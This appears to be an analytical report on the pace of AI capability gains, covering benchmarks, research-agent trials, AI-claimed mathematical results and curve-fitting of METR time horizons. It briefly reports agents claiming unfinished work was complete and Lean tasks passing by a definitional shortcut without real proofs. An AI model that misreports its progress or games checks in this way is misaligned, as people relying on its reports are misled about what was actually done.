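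Scores on Tier 4 rose much later. Reasoning models had existed for ten months when Grok 4 scored 2%, so their arrival alone cannot explain the timing. More likely, successive models improved steadily, solving the easier problems first and then the harder ones.

FrontierScience provides less evidence about timing because the published comparison includes only one model without reasoning training. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differ by 65 points on the olympiad set, but OpenAI released them 19 months apart, with several generations of models in between.

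### Contamination, wrong answers and replaced questions

GPQA has been public since 2023, so its questions may have entered the training text of later models. Contamination can raise a score gradually, as copies spread across the web, or all at once, if a developer trains on very similar questions. In one example of the second effect, Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on part of their benchmark and tested it on different questions from the same generator. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 53%, about five points below GPT-5.4. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, but someone who saw only the scores could mistake the gain for a jump in general scientific ability.

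Keeping questions private reduces the risk that models have already seen them and makes it possible to test whether they have. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If access had inflated the results, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the others. With so few problems, a small effect can't be ruled out, but there is no sign of a large one. For FrontierScience, OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) says that the company withheld more than 500 questions for a similar check. *ScienceArena* has no withheld questions, and its 2026 exams may not be new to the models, because developers do not disclose exactly when their training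 data ends.

If a benchmark's answer key contains errors, a model that answers every question correctly still scores below 100%, so progress appears to stall near that score even if models keep improving. Song and colleagues note that popular science benchmarks contain such errors, which may account for some of the last few questions that models miss on GPQA Diamond. Correcting the key raises all later scores at once, so a chart of scores by date shows a jump that doesn't reflect better models.

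The way developers choose questions can also make later progress look faster. While building FrontierScience, OpenAI discarded olympiad questions that its own models answered correctly. Those models had missed some of the remaining questions by chance, so a new model would gain a few points even if it were no better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same selection puts OpenAI's older models at a disadvantage against competitors.

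Rerunning older models on the corrected questions would remove much of this uncertainty. On Tier 4, running GPT-5.4 Pro again under the same token limit would show how much of the 50-point rise between March and June 2026 came from better models.

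## Which research work agents can complete

By autumn 2026, agents could do most of the engineering that computational research requires. They were much less reliable at reproducing a whole paper, and two agents given open research questions failed to work out which experiments would answer them. In the same months, models proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. One reason for the difference is that a computer can check each step of a proof but not whether an experiment was worth running.

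### Replicating papers and analysing data

Replication is the most closely defined kind of research because the agent has a published result to reproduce. The difficulty depends on what the agent starts with. CORE-Bench supplies a study's original code and data, so the agent only has to get the code running and report the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the best score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. The maintainers then declared the benchmark solved.

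Scores on entire papers are far lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the leading models score below 20% on ReplicationBench, which covers complete astrophysics papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 test, PRBench, in which no agent reproduced a physics paper from beginning to end.

People also often fail to reproduce published results. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a team that requested the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen *Science* papers and reported in 2018 that it had reproduced the findings of only 26%. Another researcher tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. Some papers leave out details that nobody could guess, so scores on replication tests may level off well below 100% even if agents keep improving.

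Agents scored similarly low on data analysis in 2025. Stanford HAI reports a score of about 17% on BixBench, which consists of real bioinformatics analyses. On UnivEarth, which asks questions about satellite observations of the Earth, agents answered 33% correctly and their code failed 58% of the time.

On a 2026 benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, the best configurations finished 20. Three quarters of the failed runs in the Claude Code harness ended with the agent reporting that the work was complete. An agent that fails openly is still useful to someone who can step in, but in these runs somebody has to check the work to discover the failure.

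The newest models have done much better on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from research workflows that include analysing data, running simulations and fitting models. Gusev and Bernal Neira give these scores:

| Model | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | Benchmark team |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | Benchmark team |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | Developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% | Developer |

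OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July 2026 and Astra on 3 September, so its best score rose by 43 points in eight weeks. This is the strongest sign of a sudden gain in any of these tests. But the benchmark team measured the two lower scores and the developers reported the two higher ones, so a different harness may account for part of the difference. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness alone moved Astra's score by about 36 points.

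### Two unpublished research questions

In more open-ended work, the agent is given a question and has to decide how to answer it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' results as if they were conference submissions.

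The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model have drifted beyond what it can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on rented GPUs and full web access, and it could start subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The team intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers.

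| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and humans helped only with the bug fix and routine matters such as credentials. This surprised the team's collaborators. Before seeing any results, nine of the eleven who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

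Both agents also started with sensible ideas, which the graders said resembled their own first approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

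More feedback did not help. The agents' AI reviewer identified many of the weaknesses that the human graders later named, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A record of acceptances and rejections would not show all of the progress. In trial runs without reasoning, Opus 4.8 made the same mistakes of judgement as it did with reasoning, but it also skimmed the literature and wrote so badly that the team did not send the papers to the graders. Reasoning improved the papers, but they were still rejected. If models continue to improve in this way, the first acceptance will look abrupt, even though graders who score each part of the work could have predicted it.

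The team reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and found most of the same faults. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It improved on Opus in one respect, by finding a dataset in which the drift had occurred naturally.

The evidence covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which may have influenced the design. Even so, the agents broke basic rules that can be checked with little room for bias. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would normally mean rejection without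 review.

A system built around the same model did better when a program could score its work. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Google's ScientistTwo uses Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments and takes its problems from conference papers. It reportedly improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases. The average cost was about $3,800 per problem in a sample of 33. Nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be on a par with accepted ones, but most of the evidence comes from the system's builders.

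Each of ScientistTwo's problems came with a dataset and an automatic score, so the system could compare attempts without judging what would make a convincing experiment. SDE's projects gave models a similar advantage, because software tested every candidate they proposed. Opus 4.8 may therefore be close to publishable work on questions where results can be scored automatically, but far from it on questions that require judging what would make a convincing experiment.

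### Agents that choose their own problems

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University let groups of agents choose their own problems within a given scope, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming (a branch of optimisation). They gave the agents scientific papers and software, and required them to keep making correct and useful progress. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

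Within a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. In some drafts the agents claim to disprove published conjectures, but in most they report ordinary advances, such as a sharper version of a known bound. In a sixth area, catalysis, they proposed eight programmes of laboratory work, but no one has carried out any of them. Most of the work came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, and the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at per-token prices.

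The authors had checked only part of this when they released it, and found no major scientific error in that part. They estimate that checking everything would take one person more than seven months, assuming three days for each paper or programme. Some results have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, but the authors had not yet confirmed that the statements proved in Lean match those in the drafts.

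A computer can accept a proof of the wrong statement. In one 2026 project, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. The Purdue agents made a related mistake when they reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation models. Another agent then found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the bounds remained certified. A later campaign raised the number to 203.

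These results seem much better than those of Kirgis and colleagues, but the two projects differ greatly. The Purdue agents were mostly newer models and worked mainly on theory, where proofs and exact calculations can expose errors. They could also drop any problem that was too hard, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS test had to answer the question they were given. A researcher who can choose from hundreds of problems can publish regularly while failing at most of them. To compare the projects fairly, someone would have to give the newer agents a fixed, unpublished question and have the researchers who wrote it grade the answer.

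### Whether the gains are steady

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that most evidence of what agents cannot do is out of date. They separate tests that researchers ran once, which describe particular models on a particular date, from tests that researchers repeated on later models. Only repeated tests can show progress, and all the ones they found show large gains. For example, on MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions, the record rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026. They conclude that the trend is "steady rather than sudden".

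The scores on Terminal-Bench Science suggest that a failure by Opus 4.8 is weak evidence about what Astra can do. But repeated tests can give too favourable a picture, because researchers have more reason to rerun a benchmark when they expect scores to have changed.

The evidence for steady progress is weaker because most comparisons give only a first and last score, which can't distinguish a gradual rise from a single large jump. The case for steady progress therefore depends mainly on measurements of task length, which include many more models but cover software and research tasks generally. But Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the doubling time for task length has fallen from about seven months to about four, which would mean that growth has sped up, though not necessarily through a sudden jump.

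### Work at the bench

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI models helps people with laboratory work. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of participants with access succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it shows no sudden gain up to that point and does not cover later models.

### First solutions to open problems

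A first solution to an open problem is a poor measure of a jump, because the earlier success rate on that problem is always zero. It is more informative when we also know who checked the solution, what humans contributed, how many attempts failed, and how close the nearest earlier result was.

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. Astra reportedly solved five across all attempts, which together cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution.

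The fixed-budget comparison covers the same problems for every model, but it is too small to establish a level shift. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good, any problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The chance that Astra solved both would then be one in four. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate between about 0.4% and 10%, and a model with no successes could still have a true rate of about 5%.

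Five problems that only Astra could solve would be stronger evidence, since the chance would fall to 1 in 32. But the other models would need to have had the same number of attempts, or the difference could come from the money spent.

Reports of a system's successes can give a misleading impression of its reliability if they leave out the failed attempts. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a largely automatic screening of 700 Erdős problems, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Experts graded 200 of these and found 63 correct, but only 13 answered the question in a meaningful way, and most of those were rediscoveries.

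Rediscoveries have also been mistaken for new results. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions in existing papers that the person who runs a website on these problems did not know about. The literature search was useful, but it did not produce new solutions.

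In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used known tools in a new setting, and that mathematicians had to tidy up its proof. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University thinks people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture was true.

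Anthropic employees soon said that their own model, Claude Mythos, could solve the problem too, often by a different route (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*). One of them took this as a sign that models could already make many discoveries nobody had asked them to attempt. If so, the date of a first solution may show when someone tried the problem rather than when a model became able to solve it. But the second attempt was easier if the model or the people running it knew that the conjecture was false, since experts had got this wrong.

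### The zeros of the Riemann zeta function

Some open problems have a numerical record, so a jump can be measured in years. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians have proved only that at least a certain share of them do. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%.

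Norman Levinson proved a share of one third in 1974, Brian Conrey raised it to two fifths in 1989, and the 41.6% dates from 2020. The record rose by about 0.18 percentage points a year from 1974 to 2020, and at that rate it would have reached 42.7% in 2026. Claude's result is 24.5 points above that, equal to more than 130 years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress was slower after 1989, and if the trend is measured from then, the lead is over 450 years. Either figure would be a large jump by AI Impacts' measure, though the history is short and such bounds tend to rise in steps, whenever someone finds a better method.

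This is a level shift in mathematics, but it does not imply one in the ability of AI models. A model only slightly better than its predecessor could find an argument that the predecessor narrowly missed, and the record would still jump. People also noticed this metric only afterwards. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis, and the new bound was a by-product.

The employee, who is not a mathematician, left the mathematical choices to Claude. The failures are unusually well documented. Anthropic reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. The employee asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians validated the paper, Claude produced a formal proof, and a later proof independently reached the same bounds by a different method.

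### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can. The proof covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, not the versions most people have in mind.

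About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as in the Riemann case. OpenAI said the internal model behind them was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Because both the model and the amount of computation were exceptional, the result cannot show how much the model alone contributed. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, but independent reviewers had still not finished reviewing the 166-page report later that month.

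OpenAI's result had close precursors. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for producing such breakdowns with an irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then worked with Claude and Codex for about a year to extend it to smooth forces in two related systems of equations, and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. Whoever deserves the credit, the pattern resembles what Christiano expects, with slightly weaker results appearing before the famous one.

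OpenAI said in September that the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), it published 722 manuscripts from the model. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that those without one may contain errors. TNW's report on the release highlights a proof of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, for one special class of geometric objects. That proof did not follow the standard procedure.

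A chart of AI-written mathematics by date would show an enormous jump on 6 October, but much of this is due to OpenAI publishing everything at once. Readers also can't tell much about the model's success rate from the total without knowing how many problems it attempted. Experts would have to compare each manuscript with the closest earlier result to separate important advances from small extensions of known theorems.

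### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods existed, but they all took about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that c cannot be made arbitrarily small.

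On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model of theirs had disproved it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where O hides a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n takes the place of c. It eventually falls below any fixed number, so ETH is false if the proofs are right. But it falls extremely slowly, as this table shows (with base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1):

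| Number of variables | 2¹⁶ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log log n / √log n | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At 2¹⁶, or 65,536, variables, the formula gives no advantage over trying every assignment. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates, under simplifying assumptions, that no algorithm of this type beats the best older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so a puzzle that large could not be written down. The discovery therefore makes no difference to a plot of the time needed to solve puzzles that could be written down.

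The effect is larger in theoretical computer science, though smaller than early reports suggested. Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to prove that many other problems have no fast algorithm. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, citing *WIRED*, reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination.

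Brunner and colleagues show that much of this work still holds in a slightly weaker form. The satisfiability hypothesis, an older conjecture from 1990, rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power such as n^0.99, which the new algorithms do not do. For example, finding a closed route through every point of a flat network was thought to require an exponent of about √n. If the older conjecture is true, the exponent still cannot be as low as n^0.49.

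Both companies checked their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker running time than its paper, but the result still refutes ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Three people had spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable, and nobody had worked through all of the material when the companies announced the results (Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*).

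Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. In November, specialists still described the status of ETH differently. Brunner and colleagues treat it as refuted, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two papers claim to refute it, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) refers to "reported" algorithms.

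The experts' surprise also depended on their prior beliefs. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi told the news agency AFP that he was surprised. Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, and he expects AI to take over much of problem-solving.

The companies say their models reached nearly identical proofs on the same day, 16 October. Neither company had published yet, so this is better evidence than the unit-distance problem that more than one model had become capable of the work. It also makes it unlikely that only one company had made a great leap. But both models might have found the proof months earlier if someone had asked them to try, or both companies' models might have improved sharply at about the same time. Testing older models could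 help settle this, if they had no web access and had finished training before the proofs came out.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

Credit is harder to assign when a discovery depends on people's unpublished data. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen gave a different account, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

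If the group is right, the nearest earlier result was its own unpublished work, and people supplied much of what the model needed. Claude may still have added something important, such as a connection the group had missed. A formal proof shows that a theorem is true regardless of who had the idea, but biology has no equivalent check. Even confirming the enzyme would not settle who deserves credit. The best way to measure Claude's contribution would be to give an older model the same findings and see how far it gets.

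## Testing a progress curve for a break

Testing whether AI progress as a whole has changed pace takes comparable measurements over several years and a rule for deciding whether the later ones continue the earlier trend. A single proof, however surprising, isn't enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon are two long series that come close to providing such measurements. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. Both series have risen faster since 2024. It is less clear whether that was a level shift, a slope change or both, and whether the pace picked up again in late 2025.

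### Eight candidate curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which compares how well eight curves predict later results from earlier ones. It uses four metrics:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, which applies the two-parameter item response formula to individual answers from FrontierMath and several competition-style benchmarks
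- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

The choice of data points can affect the apparent pace, so Epoch AI prepared each metric in four ways. One version kept only the models that beat every earlier release. Another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series. One held the best score flat until the next record, and the other drew a straight line between records, which prevents frequent releases from looking like fast progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

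The next table lists the curves, where y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | y = a₁ + b₁t for models without reasoning training, y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | Constant within each group, with any difference in height and slope |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two that meet at a date the software chooses | Changes once at most |
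| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

When fitting a line with a possible break, the software accepts the break only if it lowers the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. For n data points, the BIC is n × ln(mean squared error) plus ln n for each parameter. A break adds two parameters, its date and a second slope, so with 12 points it must cut the squared error by about a third. Because the software also searches for the best date, it can sometimes find an improvement of that size by chance.

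### Predicting scores that the curve has not seen

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. In expanding-window cross-validation, a researcher fits a curve to the early data, predicts everything later, adds one observation and repeats. Each fit uses only the data a forecaster could have had at that date.

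A few ECI scores are enough to show the method, although Epoch AI required at least four or five points before the first prediction. A straight line fitted to the scores of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts 129.7 for September 2024 and 130.3 for December. o1-preview scored 135.9 and o1 scored 142.7, so the predictions were 6.2 and 12.4 points too low, a root mean square error of 9.8. When the line is refitted with o1-preview included, it predicts 134.0 for o1, which is 8.7 points too low.

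Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose predictions up to six months ahead as its main test. It also calculated errors for the next release alone and for horizons of three, nine and twelve months.

Epoch AI then checked how much each ranking depended on a few observations by dropping one release at a time or, in the daily series, one block of days at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials was also counted among the best-performing curves. With 20 or fewer releases, a curve could qualify by beating the winner in a single trial. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

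The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast, so Epoch AI found both a level shift and a slope change on these metrics. But several accelerating curves predicted each metric nearly as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact growth rate.

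On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and even the first predictions used data up to January 2025, after o1 was released. It would be easy to miss a break in a series that short.

The three positive results also come from largely the same model releases and mainly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. Its result is consistent with the argument that reinforcement learning should help most where answers are easy to check, but it offers little direct evidence about chemistry or biology.

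Cross-validation also can't remove hindsight from the choice of candidate curves. In June 2024 nobody outside the developers could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because none had come out. Epoch AI included that curve after seeing what happened, so its success is better evidence of what happened than of whether anyone could have forecast the break.

### How fast METR's time horizon has doubled

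METR gives each model the same software tasks that people have attempted, then relates the model's success to the time people needed. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, its original formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α and β are specific to the model. The time horizon is the value of t at which p equals 50%.

METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and recalculated the trend. The table shows how many days the best horizon took to double.

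| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Horizons that double every 197 days grow 3.6-fold a year, while those that double every 89 days grow more than 17-fold. Progress sped up with either set of tasks, but the recent pace METR measured depended on which set it used. With the new tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper.

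The result also depends on the period measured. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time was about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to then. He noted that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without producing any very large jump. On those numbers, the acceleration looks like a change in slope that took place over more than a year.

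Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons more than their growth rate. METR's method treats each human time as exact, although METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time would stay the same because every horizon would be multiplied by the same number. An error that grows with task length could still make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short.

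### When equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and constrained to rise with human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes.

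Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian held back whole families of tasks and predicted the results, their two statistical models were more accurate than their baseline version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was in predictions for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

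METR's new estimates put GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60 minutes in early 2025. In between, the best models crossed the flat stretch, where tasks differ in length but hardly in difficulty, which may explain part of the fast growth in 2024. But if horizons kept doubling at the same pace after that stretch, underlying ability must have risen faster in 2025 than in 2024, and the acceleration would be real but later than it looks on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons themselves grew exponentially.

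By spring 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. Since 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR's January doubling times also predate its March correction of a statistical mistake that affected its estimates.

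METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker where judgement matters. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Measuring how fast models improve at such tasks would require repeated tests of the same kind, because these results show only their current level.

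### A sigmoid in place of an exponential

The same horizons can suggest an approaching plateau if an analyst chooses a different curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with the formula

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂))),

where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. They used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Growth on a sigmoid is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and their fit put that point at 6 June 2025.

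They also proposed a model with two separate sources of progress:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)).

Here b is the ability of base models and r is the contribution of reasoning, which counts only for models that use it. Each follows its own sigmoid, with an inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning kept overall growth going after base models began to level off, and continuing that growth would require another breakthrough of similar size.

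The next table gives the mean squared errors. Their square roots are easier to interpret, because they show the typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.4 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.7 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.8 | 23 minutes |
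| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.7 | 54 minutes |

These errors are weak evidence for the sigmoid because they measure how well each curve fits the points used to draw it. A complicated enough curve could pass through all 15 points and still make absurd predictions. The single sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two.

The curves were also fitted to minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes, the measure in the table. METR's curve minimises errors on a logarithmic scale, where mistaking 2 minutes for 4 counts as much as mistaking 2 hours for 4. When errors are measured in minutes, those on the longest horizons dominate. A 50-minute miss on the final model alone would add 167 to the mean squared error. The last row shows how much this matters, because two exponentials can reproduce METR's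 single one exactly if the reasoning term is zero. The two exponentials did worse only because they were not fitted to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison unfair.

### The fitted ceiling against later horizons

Ge and colleagues give no number for the ceiling, but their inflection date allows an estimate. METR's old figures were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The curve must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

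Models exceeded that ceiling almost immediately. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks. The 95% interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide for that estimate to refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6's result refuted it in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the lower end of the interval around that model's 12-hour horizon at 5.3 hours, still well above the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview later reached about four hours at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the 50% that Ge and colleagues used.

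Even if one sigmoid fails, progress could still plateau later. Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection later by one doubling time barely changes the early part of the curve, so early data cannot determine the ceiling. METR rejects sigmoid fits partly because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. It also says it has seen no evidence of slowing.

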